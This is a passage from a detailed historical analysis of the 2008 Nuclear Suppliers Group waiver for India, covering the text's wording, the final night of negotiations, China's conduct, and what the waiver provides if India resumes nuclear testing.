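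As worded, the waiver is based on the commitments in paragraph 2, and it mentions Mukherjee's statement only as India's restatement of them. On this reading, anything that Mukherjee said but paragraph 2 omits is not part of the waiver's basis. Verhagen told the Dutch parliament that the statement was one of the decision's two bases, and he listed a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first among India's promises. The adopted text does not support him on that pledge, because paragraph 2 does not include it and India could not "reiterate" a commitment that was not listed there.

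The words "and will implement" slightly favour India, since they commit members to applying the policy as well as announcing it. They do not oblige any member to sell, because the clauses that follow provide only that members "may" transfer goods.

The phrase "without prejudice to national positions thereon" came from Argentina and Brazil, for reasons unrelated to testing. Both countries defended access to enrichment and reprocessing technology. The commitments in paragraph 2 include India's support for limiting the spread of that technology, a commitment Mukherjee had just repeated. If the NSG based its decision on that commitment without qualification, other governments might later claim that all 45 members had endorsed it. Argentina and Brazil apparently wanted to make clear that accepting India's promise did not mean sharing the policy behind it.

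The phrase is general, however, and covers national positions on all of India's commitments, including the moratorium. Indian officials told Varadarajan that they regarded it as an unexpected bonus, because they thought it would give other members more room to judge for themselves if one member ever demanded an end to supplies. But a government that believed the waiver would lapse after an Indian test could also cite the phrase, saying that this was its national position and that the NSG had adopted the text without prejudice to it.

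### Two accounts of the same sentence

Both sides claimed the result. On the day of the decision, Mukherjee told reporters in New Delhi that the NSG had adopted a "clean waiver" that fully met India's expectations (Mukherjee 2008, *Statement by Minister of External Affairs Mr. Pranab Mukherjee*). Six weeks later he compared the NSG decision to a passport and India's bilateral agreements to visas. He assured parliament that India's "strategic programme", meaning its weapons, was not affected (Mukherjee 2008, *Suo-Motu Statement by Mr. Pranab Mukherjee, Minister of External Affairs*). He mentioned neither the moratorium nor his own statement of 5 September.

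Verhagen told his parliament that the decision was valid for as long as India kept its voluntary commitments. The Dutch had told India this during the talks and repeated it in a national statement after the adoption. According to Kimball (2008), Japan also stated that the members had granted the exemption on condition that India continued to observe its commitments. Kimball thought the link should have been unambiguous, but argued that paragraph 3 undeniably made India's pledges part of the basis for the waiver.

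Lewis worried that India believed it had protected itself against the consequences of a test, while the other governments believed they could still isolate it again. "One of the two parties is wrong," he wrote. The members could adopt the sentence because it did not require them to decide which party was wrong. In practice, only an Indian test would settle that question.

Some early reports added to the confusion. Germany did not send the adopted text to the IAEA until 10 September, according to the IAEA's *Communication dated 10 September 2008 received from the Permanent Mission of Germany* (2008). On 8 September the Indian Express mistakenly printed the second draft, which lacked the new words, and the Indian foreign ministry had to correct it. The testing moratorium is still in paragraph 2(g), where it had been since August, but Rediff's agency report *No direct reference to nuclear tests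 in NSG waiver document* and Srivastava both gave the impression that the waiver did not mention testing. India had kept mention of testing out of the clauses on what the members would do.

### Whether the pledge secured the waiver

Austria presented the moratorium pledge as the breakthrough. *Nuclear supplier countries approve US-India deal* (2008), an agency report in China Daily, says the members reached agreement on Saturday when Austria, one of the last to hold out, secured a formal Indian pledge to uphold the moratorium. The timing does not fit, because India had issued the pledge on Friday morning, about a day before the decision. The same report also says that Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had been holding out for something stronger.

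Austria's claim makes more sense as an explanation meant for voters. The country's election was three weeks away. Mukherjee's statement and the reference to it in paragraph 3 gave ministers the visible concession they had wanted.

Phil Goff defended New Zealand's decision more carefully. He said on 7 September that India's formal statement had addressed his government's concerns "to a significant degree", and noted that the waiver referred to India's undertakings (Scoop's *Nuclear Suppliers Group approves Indian exemption* (2008)). He cited the moratorium, the Additional Protocol and India's promise on enrichment and reprocessing. But the statement met none of the five conditions he had set in August. Goff acknowledged this when he added that New Zealand had pressed for the strongest possible safeguards and "in the end" had accepted the consensus.

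Ireland's foreign minister, Micheál Martin, was less enthusiastic. When an opposition member accused the government of having "thrown in the towel", he said that it had accepted the deal "reluctantly" but had obtained "demonstrable improvements", according to The Irish Times' *Higgins accuses Government of 'rolling over' on Indian nuclear deal*.

These ministers were all defending a decision to people who had wanted them to hold out, so they had reason to emphasize India's pledge. The order of events suggests that the pledge played a smaller role. It revived the talks on Friday and gave Norway and the Netherlands something to cite once automatic termination had proved impossible to secure. That probably helped some governments accept a text they had been resisting. But according to Srivastava, Friday's session ended without agreement at about half past two on Saturday morning. The main obstacle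 was still whether trade should stop automatically if India tested.

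## The night of 5–6 September 2008, the last holdouts and China

The Netherlands and Norway gave way on Friday evening, once the members had added the reference to Mukherjee's statement to the waiver. Switzerland followed during the night. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out until Saturday morning, slightly longer than China. The fullest account of this sequence comes from Varadarajan, who waited outside the meeting with about thirty other journalists and later interviewed diplomats who had taken part. He named none of them, and he warns in *Why China did what it did at NSG* (2008) that their accounts sometimes contradict one another.

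### Friday evening

The members met at Japan's mission, on the 27th floor of an office tower. They started at 10 a.m. and broke up at two the next morning, according to *Dateline Vienna*, a short post Varadarajan (2008) wrote when the session ended. An East European diplomat told him that during the day everyone had expected a deadlock. The Indian delegation received bad reports until about 7 p.m., better ones for a while, and bad ones again at midnight.

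The talks probably went better for a time because of the agreement on paragraph 3. M.K. Narayanan, India's national security adviser, said the next day that Mukherjee's statement had had an "electrifying effect" on undecided governments and that two or three, which he did not name, had agreed "straightaway", according to Rediff's *India to convey disappointment over China's stand* (2008). If he meant the Netherlands and Norway, he exaggerated their speed, since they had the statement on Friday morning and held out until the evening.

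The Americans ran several small drafting groups in parallel and took each group's changes to the Indian delegation for approval, then to the full meeting. Apart from the new opening of paragraph 3, the changes Varadarajan lists are minor. The six had "partnership with India" changed to "cooperation with India" because they did not want the group to call a country outside the NPT its partner. The chair's consultations with India would now cover how members implemented the guidelines as well as changes to them. Some members tried hard to delete the sentence that linked India's adoption of future rules to prior consultation, but it stayed in. None of the changes included the automatic end to trade that the remaining critics were still demanding.

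Many delegates knew little about the higher-level talks. At 11 p.m. Varadarajan asked one who had come out of the meeting what was going on. He said he didn't really know, because "Presidents and Ministers" were telephoning one another to get every country on board. Delegates like him could reliably describe the drafting, but they could only guess why a government changed its mind.

By 1 a.m., Switzerland had told the Americans that it would agree. The drafting groups stopped shortly after 1:30, and the session adjourned at 2 a.m. (Srivastava says 2:30). Governments in other time zones still had to make the remaining decisions, so the table converts the times Varadarajan gives. Times are for Saturday 6 September unless marked otherwise.

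| Event | Vienna | New Delhi | Beijing | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two senior Chinese diplomats leave the main room | About midnight | 3:30 a.m. | 6 a.m. | 6 p.m. Friday |
| Switzerland has agreed | By 1 a.m. | 4:30 a.m. | 7 a.m. | 7 p.m. Friday |
| The session adjourns | 2 a.m. | 5:30 a.m. | 8 a.m. | 8 p.m. Friday |
| China decides to support the waiver | 7 a.m. | 10:30 a.m. | 1 p.m. | 1 a.m. |
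| The session is due to resume | 11 a.m. | 2:30 p.m. | 5 p.m. | 5 a.m. |
| The members reach consensus | 11:56 a.m. | 3:26 p.m. | 5:56 p.m. | 5:56 a.m. |

Varadarajan gives China's decision in Beijing time and says it came "barely four hours" before the consensus, but his two times are almost five hours apart. Either he miscounted or China decided nearer to 2 p.m. in Beijing. Either way, it decided well before the session resumed.

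### Who was still undecided at 2 a.m.

In his first account, published on 9 September, Varadarajan listed Austria, China, Ireland and New Zealand as undecided when the session adjourned. Two days later, after more interviews, he added Japan. He wrote that Japan agreed first, then China, then the other three. By Srivastava's account, New Zealand and Switzerland had accepted the revised text, which left only Austria and Ireland, "reportedly egged on by the Chinese".

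Varadarajan is more likely to be right about New Zealand. Sengupta and Mazzetti (2008) reported in the New York Times, in *Atomic Club Votes to End Restrictions on India*, that American officials had to press Austria, China and New Zealand hardest. The Arms Control Association also names New Zealand, with Austria and Ireland, as one of the three countries that apparently resisted longest. Phil Goff, New Zealand's disarmament minister, mentioned only Ireland and Austria as like-minded countries in his statement after the decision. Srivastava is also unreliable on times. He says the deliberations lasted 76 hours, but Thursday morning to Saturday noon is only about 50. He says the members talked for three hours on Saturday, but by Varadarajan's times they needed less than one.

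Japan's position is harder to establish. Srivastava lists it with France, Britain and Russia among the states that reiterated their strong support on the first day. Varadarajan had expected Japan to back the waiver quietly, with some reservations. But the diplomats he interviewed afterwards treated it as a seventh objector, and one European country nicknamed the six and Japan the "seven dwarfs". Japan was also among the countries that declared, after the decision, what they expected to happen to the waiver if India tested. The Japanese government may well have wanted the waiver and the reactor orders while hoping that the six would secure stronger wording on nuclear tests. That would explain why some observers counted it as a supporter and others as a holdout.

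If Tokyo agreed before Beijing, it did so between 2 a.m. and 7 a.m. on Saturday in Vienna (9 a.m. to 2 p.m. in Japan). Japan's prime minister, Yasuo Fukuda, had announced his resignation a few days earlier, which could have slowed a decision, though no such link appears in the accounts of the night.

### The American calls

Condoleezza Rice made at least two dozen calls about the waiver over two days while travelling in North Africa, according to unnamed administration officials who spoke to Sengupta and Mazzetti. On Saturday she told reporters on her plane that she had spoken "at least to the Irish, the Austrians, the Chinese", according to Scoop's *Remarks En Route to Algiers, Algeria*. She had discussed the matter in person with New Zealand's prime minister and foreign minister on an earlier visit.

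American diplomats lobbied foreign ministries at the same time. Indian officials told Varadarajan that it had taken a series of "fairly real time demarches" from Washington to get the last objections withdrawn. The phrase suggests that when a delegation objected in Vienna, the Americans raised it with that delegation's government almost at once. For two weeks the Indian officials had been frustrated, and at times angry, at how the United States was handling the group. By Saturday they were in awe of the American campaign, and slightly worried that the United States could one day run a similar one to have the waiver revoked.

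The nine-hour adjournment helped the Americans because it was Friday evening in Washington and Saturday morning or midday in Beijing, Tokyo and Wellington, so they could reach ministers in those capitals at reasonable hours. In Vienna and Dublin it was the middle of the night. This may partly explain why Japan and China answered before Austria and Ireland, though it does not explain the delay from New Zealand, which had all of Saturday afternoon to decide.

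Rice would not tell reporters what she had said in the calls, only that everybody had taken everyone else's concerns seriously and "we found a way to bridge those concerns". A few days later, Squassoni (2008) wrote in *Missed Opportunity* that the group had succumbed to "enormous pressure" from President Bush and his administration. Howard Berman, the House committee chairman, wanted to check whether the administration had made side deals with members for their votes, for instance by promising that they could sell India technology that American law kept American companies from selling. He raised this as a question and offered no evidence of such a deal.

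In Dublin the following month, the opposition politician Michael D. Higgins similarly asked what pressure Rice had applied and whether Bush had telephoned the taoiseach, Ireland's prime minister, according to The Irish Times. Rice had confirmed that she had been in contact with the Irish, but Higgins's question is not evidence that Bush called. The foreign minister, Micheál Martin, denied that the government had "capitulated", according to the Irish Examiner's *Martin denies capitulation in nuclear deal*.

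The government said Ireland had become isolated. *Ireland's 'David' succumbs to nuclear 'Goliaths'*, in the Irish Times, reported that Martin would tell parliament that a very large majority of members were coming to support the waiver, including several that normally shared Ireland's position on disarmament. The government also thought it significant that Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, strongly supported the deal. Martin had an interest in making the decision look unavoidable, but his description of the meeting matches Varadarajan's. By 2 a.m. Ireland had lost the support of the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland, half of the group with which it had opened the August meeting.

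Goff's statement in Wellington does not mention any American calls. According to Scoop, he said that when New Zealand accepted the consensus, it told the other members that they would need to be vigilant in implementing the waiver and that it would monitor them closely. The Austrian government, which was facing an election, presented the outcome as an Indian concession. All three governments said little or nothing about the United States when they explained their change of position. But after the decision, one diplomat told Reuters anonymously that "a lot of us felt pressured to some extent" by the Americans, and that few members were totally satisfied.

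Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had all dropped their objections to the waiver by the time the members reconvened at 11 a.m. They approved it 56 minutes later. One diplomat commented "NPT RIP?" to Reuters, and another said that the approval met with "complete silence".

### What China did in Vienna

China had avoided committing itself beforehand. On 1 September the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a commentary by Fan Jishe, a researcher at a state academy, who accused the United States of a double standard and of asking the NSG to open a "back door" for India. When an American diplomat asked the Chinese foreign ministry about it the next day, an official replied that these were Fan's private views and that China's position had not changed. He said China understood India's energy needs but hoped the NSG would find a "balanced approach" that also upheld non-proliferation.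 In *MFA Says No Change in China's Position on Nuclear Supplier Group* (2008), the US Embassy in Beijing called this "calculated ambiguity" and could not tell whether the commentary signalled a coming change.

India still expected China's support. Rediff (2008) reported that Narayanan had in August praised China's "very correct" stand at the IAEA, where, he said, Pakistan "did its damnedest to block us".

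By Thursday 4 September the six could see that most members favoured the waiver, and they asked larger countries for help. Australia, Canada and Germany refused, but China agreed. This account comes from diplomats outside the six. A diplomat from one of the six told Varadarajan that his group had always been "wary" of China because its interests were very different from theirs. Both accounts can be true, because the six may have sought China's help without trusting it.

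China gave several of the six states' proposals "quiet but clear support", according to the same diplomat or one of his colleagues. A European diplomat said the Chinese helped procedurally and did not want to act openly. On Friday, when the six seemed to be standing firm, the Chinese delegates began to propose their own amendments. Most were minor, but many were unacceptable to India. A diplomat from the six thought they were meant to cause delay.

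China made a more important proposal, for language that might allow "other States" to seek a similar waiver, which everyone took to mean Pakistan. Almost all members, including the six, opposed it. One diplomat dismissed it as "procedural procrastination", but it fit the preference for general criteria that China had expressed in 2006.

On Friday evening, once it looked as if the members might agree after all, the Chinese began to ask for an adjournment, saying they had to wait for instructions from Beijing. Most delegates did not believe them. One pointed out that when the session ended at 2 a.m. it was already 8 a.m. in Beijing, so the delegation could easily have obtained authorisation. This objection is fair for a request made at the end of the night, even though it was a Saturday, but weaker for one made earlier in the evening, because 9 p.m. in Vienna was 3 a.m. in Beijing and the text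 was still changing.

Many of the diplomats said the American delegation did not give China much attention until then. The two delegations talked privately for several hours, and the Chinese eventually accepted the wording but still wanted more time.

Around midnight the two senior Chinese diplomats left the main room, leaving behind a "rather junior" official, presumably to collect the final draft. Some reports the next morning called this a walkout. In India, Business Standard's *Nuclear deal through with NSG waiver* went further, citing unnamed sources who said China had left the discussions altogether. Srivastava also says the Chinese delegation did not attend on Saturday.

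The evidence for a full walkout is poor. In *NSG Update @ 1050 on Saturday*, Varadarajan reports that a diplomat, apparently from the former Soviet bloc, denied on Saturday morning that there had been a walkout. The diplomat said that officials from many countries had left early and that he could confirm that Chinese colleagues were in the small working groups until just after 1:30. Some reports said a group of Chinese diplomats left at about 12:45 a.m., but none of the journalists outside had seen this. The most convincing account came from a west European diplomat, who thought the departure was a signal of impatience, because a real walkout might have let the others adopt the waiver without China.

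### India's message and China's answer

In the early hours of 6 September India issued a formal demarche asking China to back the consensus. Varadarajan says officials delivered it by telephone to the Chinese ambassador in New Delhi. According to Business Standard's *China welcomes NSG waiver* (2008), an agency report, the foreign ministry reportedly summoned him in person. If "early hours" refers to Indian time, the message could have reached the ambassador any time after 8:30 on Friday evening in Vienna, while the members were still negotiating. It may have come before the senior Chinese diplomats left the room.

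Rice also telephoned the Chinese foreign minister, Yang Jiechi. Sengupta and Mazzetti place the call "early Saturday morning" but do not give the time zone. If they meant local time where Rice was, which was within an hour of Vienna time, she may have reached him shortly before China decided. If they meant Washington time, the call came at 6 a.m. in Vienna or later, at most an hour before the time Varadarajan gives for the decision.

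China gave its answer directly to India rather than to the United States, which Indian officials thought significant. It was also practical, since India had made the formal request and Yang was due in New Delhi within days.

At 10:50 a.m., just before the session resumed, Varadarajan still listed China as a "problem area", though he thought the outcome depended on Austria, Ireland and New Zealand. Either he had not yet heard of China's assent or it came later than he afterwards reported. The Indian delegation was by then "cautiously upbeat", which suggests it already knew about China.

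### The reported call between Bush and Hu

Several accounts say President Bush called his Chinese counterpart, Hu Jintao. On Saturday morning, Varadarajan noted that an Indian television channel was reporting a possible conversation, but that there had been no official announcement and no other news source had confirmed it. Srivastava wrote on 8 September that the two presidents had "reportedly" spoken before the third day's negotiations.

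The White House spokesman, Gordon Johndroe, confirmed a different call, in which Bush and Singh congratulated each other on Saturday, according to *India, U.S. Plan Push on Atomic Agreement in Congress* (Gienger and Tirone, 2008). Neither that article nor the one in the New York Times mentions a call to Hu, although both describe Rice's contacts with the Chinese. Administration officials told reporters about Rice's call to Yang, even though it could have made China appear to give in to pressure. This makes it less likely that they kept quiet about a call to Hu to spare him that appearance.

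The timing is equally uncertain. An anonymous reader's comment under Varadarajan's 2 a.m. post attributes the story to the channel NDTV and says the call backfired because the Chinese delegation then left the meeting. In that version, Bush called before about midnight in Vienna, or 6 a.m. in Beijing. Srivastava's version allows for a call during the adjournment, when it was Friday evening in Washington and Saturday morning in Beijing. That would have been a more natural time for two presidents to talk, and still before China's decision.

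By 9 September Varadarajan was treating the call as fact, writing that it had been less about "strong-arming the Chinese and more about placating their egos". He gave no source, and the call remains unconfirmed.

### Three explanations of China's conduct

The harshest explanation is that China wanted the waiver to fail and hoped the six would take the blame. A diplomat who had represented one of the six at the meeting gave Varadarajan this explanation in an email, saying he believed China hoped for enough delay to make India walk away. The small amendments, the requests to adjourn and Srivastava's report that China called for a third round of talks are all consistent with this. Congress planned to end its work for the year on 26 September, so another meeting could have deprived Bush of his last chance to complete the deal.

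The order in which governments yielded is harder to reconcile with this theory. Varadarajan writes that China backed down only when it saw the opposition "melt away" on Saturday morning, but in his own sequence China agreed before Austria, Ireland and New Zealand. If China wanted others to block the waiver, it would have done better to wait for them. It may have learned overnight that the three were about to give in, since the diplomat says China moved once it was clear that his group would not block consensus. The Indian leadership believed instead that the three weakened because they had lost China's support. The sequence fits India's version slightly better, but no account shows what each government knew about the others between 2 a.m. and 11 a.m.

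Other diplomats thought China was mainly annoyed with the United States. The Americans had spent Friday on the six and neglected China, whose delegates had been more moderate in the full meeting. That evening, one European diplomat asked a colleague whether he had time to go out for dinner. The colleague correctly predicted that he had at least two hours, explaining that the Chinese were angry at not being consulted earlier and meant to punish the Americans for it. Another European thought the Chinese had perhaps "cooked the US a little" to teach the Americans a lesson, though he called part of his assessment speculation.

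Resentment would explain the long private talks, and perhaps why China gave its assent to India rather than to Washington, but not why China had been supporting the six since Thursday or why it asked for an opening for Pakistan. A diplomat from the six was "very certain" that more than hurt pride was involved.

Yang Jiechi rejected both explanations when he reached New Delhi on 8 September. "We did not do anything to block it," he told an Indian television channel, according to Rediff's *We did nothing to block waiver at NSG* (2008). He also said that China's policy "was set from a long time", and that China had told India of its support before the members reached consensus. By Varadarajan's times, it did so nearly five hours before. But if its policy was long settled, the Chinese foreign ministry did not say so on 2 September, when a reporter asked whether China would support the American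 draft. The spokeswoman answered that all countries had a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and that China took a positive view of the NSG's work.

India complained that China had broken a promise. Narayanan said that Hu and his prime minister, Wen Jiabao, had told Singh that China "would not be a problem", according to Dawn's *India disappointed by China's role*. An analyst writing the same day in Rediff's *Understanding China's stand at Vienna* (2008) disagreed, saying that India had asked repeatedly during three rounds of strategic dialogue but the Chinese had never given an assurance. Both claims could be true if Hu and Wen offered friendly generalities that their officials declined to turn into a commitment.

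Some people who described China's role had reasons to exaggerate it. Varadarajan warned on Saturday morning that the Americans wanted India to see China as the main villain, while opponents of the waiver wanted to make their shrinking side look bigger. Diplomats from countries with no strong view of the waiver were less critical of China than either group. One called its interventions "careful and moderate", and another found it "balanced, and not in the limelight". These diplomats had less reason to distort China's role but may have missed what it did in private.

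Most likely, China would have welcomed a delay or a waiver open to Pakistan but did not want to be the only country blocking India's waiver. Its foreign ministry had announced on 2 September that Yang would begin a visit to India on the 7th, so a lone veto would have come just before he arrived. After the vote, China's delegation head, Cheng Jingye, said he hoped the NSG would "equally address the aspirations of all parties" for peaceful nuclear power. Indian newspapers took this as a request for a similar waiver for Pakistan, according to Dawn's *China supported Pakistan at NSG*.

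China drew criticism in India despite its caution. Varadarajan (2008) observed in *Inscrutable Chinese Behaviour at NSG Meet in Vienna* that Indian officials and the Indian public blamed China alone, although it was neither the only country holding out nor the last to give way. Mukherjee told Yang of India's disappointment when they met on 8 September. Later that month Foreign Secretary Shiv Shankar Menon said the matter was "behind us now", according to Rediff.

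## What the waiver provides if India tests again

The waiver that the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted on 6 September 2008 mentions nuclear testing once, in its list of India's commitments. It has no clause on what happens if India ends its testing moratorium, so members would have to rely on their general export guidelines. The IAEA circulated the waiver "for information" as INFCIRC/734, and had published the guidelines then in force as INFCIRC/254, Part 1. Neither document is a treaty, and India did not sign either one.

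### What the members may sell

Paragraph 3(a) of the waiver suspends, for India, three clauses of the guidelines: the rule on full-scope safeguards and its two exceptions, for safety and for old contracts. Members may sell India trigger-list goods for peaceful use in civil plants under IAEA safeguards. Paragraph 3(b) allows the same for dual-use goods.

The waiver does not require any member to sell anything to India, and the guidelines expressly let suppliers add their own conditions. Four days after the decision, Squassoni (2008) noted in *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps* that Australian officials still did not intend to supply uranium to India, because Australia's own policy required full-scope safeguards. Japan had a similar policy.

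The other guidelines still apply to sales to India. A supplier must obtain a formal assurance that India will not use the goods in any nuclear explosive device. Under paragraph 10 of the guidelines, as published by the IAEA, the supplier should approve a sale only when "satisfied that the transfers would not contribute to the proliferation of nuclear weapons". Each supplier judges this for itself, so a government could cite paragraph 10 to stop selling after an Indian test without asking the other members.

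The waiver also leaves paragraph 4(d) in force. In that clause, suppliers undertake to "strive for the earliest possible implementation" of full-scope safeguards under agreements that do not yet require them. India had made the Americans remove almost the same words from their draft in July 2008. Whether paragraph 4(d) covers India is debatable, because it refers to the exceptions for safety and old contracts, not to the waiver. But a member that wanted to keep asking India to open all its plants to inspection could cite it.

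India has little formal say over future changes to these rules. The draft had referred to India's "participation" in decisions on amendments, but the final text refers only to "consultations", according to an agency comparison carried by Rediff. Under paragraph 4 of the waiver, the chair consults India about changes to the guidelines and reports to the plenary. The members can then adopt a change that India dislikes if they all agree. According to the paragraph's last sentence, consulting India will help it put amendments into effect. This gives India grounds to complain if it is not consulted, but does not give it a veto.

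The words "as revised" in paragraph 3(a) weaken India's position further. The waiver identifies the three suspended clauses by the edition of the guidelines in force in 2008, but sales must satisfy all the other provisions of the guidelines "as revised". This most naturally means that later revisions apply to India too, so the members could tighten the terms of sale without reopening the waiver, as they did in 2011 for enrichment and reprocessing.

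### From a test to a joint decision

If India explodes a nuclear device, any one member, such as New Zealand, can bring about a meeting by asking for consultations. Under paragraph 3(e), if a government considers that circumstances require consultations, the members "will meet, and then act in accordance with paragraph 16 of the Guidelines". According to the agency comparison, the draft did not mention a meeting, so it was during the final talks that the critics gained this right to be heard.

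Paragraph 3(e) sets no deadline for the members to meet. Kimball, who had campaigned against the waiver, predicted on the day of its adoption that they would hold an emergency session immediately after a test. This is likely, since few governments would want to defend refusing to discuss a nuclear test.

At the meeting, the members would follow paragraph 16(c). It applies when a supplier believes a buyer has violated an understanding resulting from the guidelines, "particularly in the case of an explosion of a nuclear device". Suppliers should then consult promptly "to determine and assess the reality and extent of the alleged violation".

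This wording suits a buyer that has promised in a treaty never to build a bomb, which India has not done. India has assured its suppliers only that it will not use their goods in explosives, and it could build a device entirely from material made in its military plants. A friendly supplier could therefore argue that the test broke no understanding. Other members would reply that paragraph 16(c) singles out nuclear explosions and that the waiver is based on commitments that include the moratorium. Paragraph 3(e) allows those members to call the meeting without first winning this argument, but they would still have to argue the point there.

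Under paragraph 16(c), while the consultations continue, suppliers "will not act in a manner that could prejudice any measure" that other suppliers may adopt concerning their own dealings with the buyer. If the United States stopped fuel deliveries, for example, and Russia immediately signed a contract to replace them, the United States could complain that Russia had undercut its measure. Each supplier "should also consider suspending transfers of Trigger List items" until the members agree on a response, but a government that considers suspension and decides against it has complied with this provision.

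Under paragraph 16(c), the members should then decide together how to respond. Their response "could include the termination of nuclear transfers to that recipient", but they could also settle for a statement of regret. Because the group decides by consensus, one state could block a joint cut-off, as the Arms Control Association pointed out. One state could also block withdrawal of the waiver. Paragraph 16 does not provide for a failure to agree, so the waiver would presumably stay in place and still permit sales.

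Other parts of paragraph 16 are firmer, but they would probably not apply. If the IAEA's board finds that a buyer has broken its safeguards agreement, NSG members have to hold a special plenary within a month, and they support suspending trigger-list sales to states that violate their non-proliferation and safeguards obligations. India's safeguards cover only its civil plants and its moratorium is voluntary, so a test using material from the military plants would break neither a safeguards agreement nor a treaty. If India had taken the material from a safeguarded reactor, the board could find a violation, and the stricter provisions would then apply.

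### What governments can do alone

Any member can stop its own sales at any time, without waiting for a meeting. Britain, for example, had refused every application to export trigger-list goods to India since March 2002. After the waiver, Rammell told parliament in *UK Nuclear Trade Policy (India)* (2008) that the government would consider applications case by case if the goods were for safeguarded civil plants. Britain made both decisions through its own licensing, and it could stop exports again the same way.

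The sources describe a legal duty to stop supplying India only for the United States. According to Squassoni, Section 129 of the Atomic Energy Act requires American nuclear exports to end if a non-nuclear-weapon state that receives them tests a nuclear device. The president can waive the cut-off, but this waiver takes at least 60 days to take effect and Congress can vote against it. American companies would therefore lose at least two months of trade even if the president wanted to excuse India.

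When the Senate approved the bilateral agreement, commonly called the 123 agreement, on 1 October 2008, senators Byron Dorgan and Jeff Bingaman proposed an amendment restating this policy, that the United States would end nuclear trade if India resumed testing. The bill's managers called the amendment unnecessary, citing the Hyde Act and the administration's own statements, and the Senate rejected it by voice vote. Republican senator Richard Lugar told his colleagues that "if India resumes testing, the 123 agreement is over".

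Kimball expected most suppliers to follow the American example because they would want to stay consistent with American law and policy, and because a test would create a widespread expectation that all members would stop trading at once. He may be right about most of them. But the demand for automatic termination failed partly because Russia and France opposed it, and if either kept selling, India would still have a supplier of reactors and fuel.

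### "Null and void" or no new condition

Several governments used national statements at the final meeting to try to settle how the waiver should be interpreted. New Zealand said it expected the exemption to "become null and void" if India tested. According to the Arms Control Association, Japan and Ireland made similar statements. Kimball also lists Austria, China, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland among the governments that spoke, and says most of them made the same point about testing as Japan.

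The statements whose content is known differ on how the waiver would end. On New Zealand's reading, it would lapse automatically, and the 1992 rule on full-scope safeguards would apply to India again the next day. Under Japan's position, the NSG would have to end the waiver itself, which it could do only if no member objected, because it decides by consensus. According to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *Statement on Initiation of Bilateral Negotiations for Japan-India Cooperation Agreement* (2010), the government had told the meeting that if India ended its moratorium, the NSG "should discontinue" the exemption and all members should stop their cooperation.

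The Dutch position combined the two. The foreign minister, Maxime Verhagen, told parliament that the decision was valid only while India kept its undertakings, according to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs. But he wrote that if India broke them, the Netherlands "and most other NSG countries" would have a reason to end cooperation, and that the Dutch would raise the matter in the group. If he had been confident that the waiver would lapse, he could have said that all the members would have to stop cooperating.

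India maintained that it had accepted no new condition. On the day of the decision, Mukherjee said the outcome matched the government's commitments to parliament, where opponents had accused it of surrendering the right to test. A senior Indian official told Varadarajan, in *NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation*, that nothing in the waiver crossed India's "red lines". But a European diplomat whose government had wanted tougher language thought the opening of paragraph 3 made a "strong link" between India's commitments and the waiver.

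The best argument for New Zealand's reading is the opening of paragraph 3, where the members base the whole policy on India's commitments. If India withdrew one of the most important of these, the members could reasonably say that the basis for the policy had gone. But the drafting history makes it hard to read an automatic cut-off into the waiver. The March 2006 draft had made sales depend on India continuing to meet its commitments, and the Americans took that condition out. The six then asked for a clause suspending the waiver after a test but did not get it, and Verhagen acknowledged that the final text left out some of the conditions the Netherlands wanted.

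India's reading is therefore the better one on whether a test would automatically end the waiver. It is weaker if India means that its promises have no bearing on the waiver, since the members named those promises as the basis of their decision.

The two readings differ less in practice than they appear to, because the guidelines contain no penalty. A supplier that kept trading after a test would be breaking the guidelines if New Zealand is right, but not if India is. On New Zealand's reading, the other members could accuse the supplier of a violation, as the United States had accused Russia over Tarapur. That might deter a cautious government, but it would not stop one that was determined to keep trading.

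### Statements in the group's records

The European diplomat told Varadarajan that the national statements were part of the NSG's internal records and that members could always refer to them. The chair issued no separate statement. The group's public statement does not mention the national statements, so outsiders know them only from what governments released and what diplomats told reporters.

The sources disagree about whether the governments made their statements before or after the members adopted the waiver. The diplomat said they made them before, but Kimball and the Dutch minister place them afterwards. The timing matters because a government that announces its interpretation first can claim that the others adopted the text knowing about it, while one that speaks afterwards is only commenting on a settled decision. Some governments may have spoken before the decision and others after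 it, but the records are closed, so nobody outside the group can check.

A statement by one member cannot commit the rest. Neither Kimball's list nor Varadarajan's includes the United States, Russia, France or Britain. Kimball added "and others", so the lists may be incomplete, but there is no evidence that Russia or France told the group they would stop selling after a test. Without such statements from them, New Zealand's statement could not show that the members shared its understanding.

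The diplomat attached more importance to two assurances his government had received in the small drafting groups. One was that no member currently intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing equipment. The other was that members would consider India's compliance with its commitments before agreeing to any nuclear sale. His government and many others repeated both assurances in their national statements. He said his country had joined the consensus mainly because of the assurances, though it had also been "leaned on at the highest levels".

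The second assurance resembles the condition the Americans removed from the March 2006 draft. As an unpublished assurance, it has less force, because a supplier could take an Indian test into account and still decide to sell. It also concerns new sales, so it might not affect a contract a supplier had already approved.

Ministers had reason to make these modest gains sound larger at home. New Zealand's prime minister, Helen Clark, said that India had given "a written assurance" on its moratorium, according to Rediff's *Statement on moratorium convinced New Zealand to back waiver* (2008). The assurance was in writing, but it described the moratorium as voluntary and unilateral. Phil Goff, her disarmament minister, said the waiver made "provision for reviewing the exemption", according to Scoop. The members agreed to consult regularly about all aspects of the waiver but, as Squassoni noted,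 did not adopt the periodic review of India's compliance that some of them had reportedly wanted.

A national statement can have more effect on the government that made it. Ten days after the decision, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *On the Adoption of the “Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India”* (2008) recorded its understanding that the NSG had acted "on condition that India would keep these commitments". When Japan was preparing to negotiate its own agreement with India in 2010, the commission recalled the government's statement in Vienna and listed minimum conditions for cooperation, including that India had kept its commitments and would continue to do so. Japan expected to share in the reactor business, so a test clause in its bilateral agreement could have consequences for India, and Japan could enforce it without Russia's consent.

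### Enrichment and reprocessing

Many members wanted the waiver to rule out enrichment and reprocessing sales to India, but others resisted, according to Varadarajan. They compromised by adding to paragraph 3(a) that sensitive exports "remain subject to paragraphs 6 and 7 of the Guidelines".

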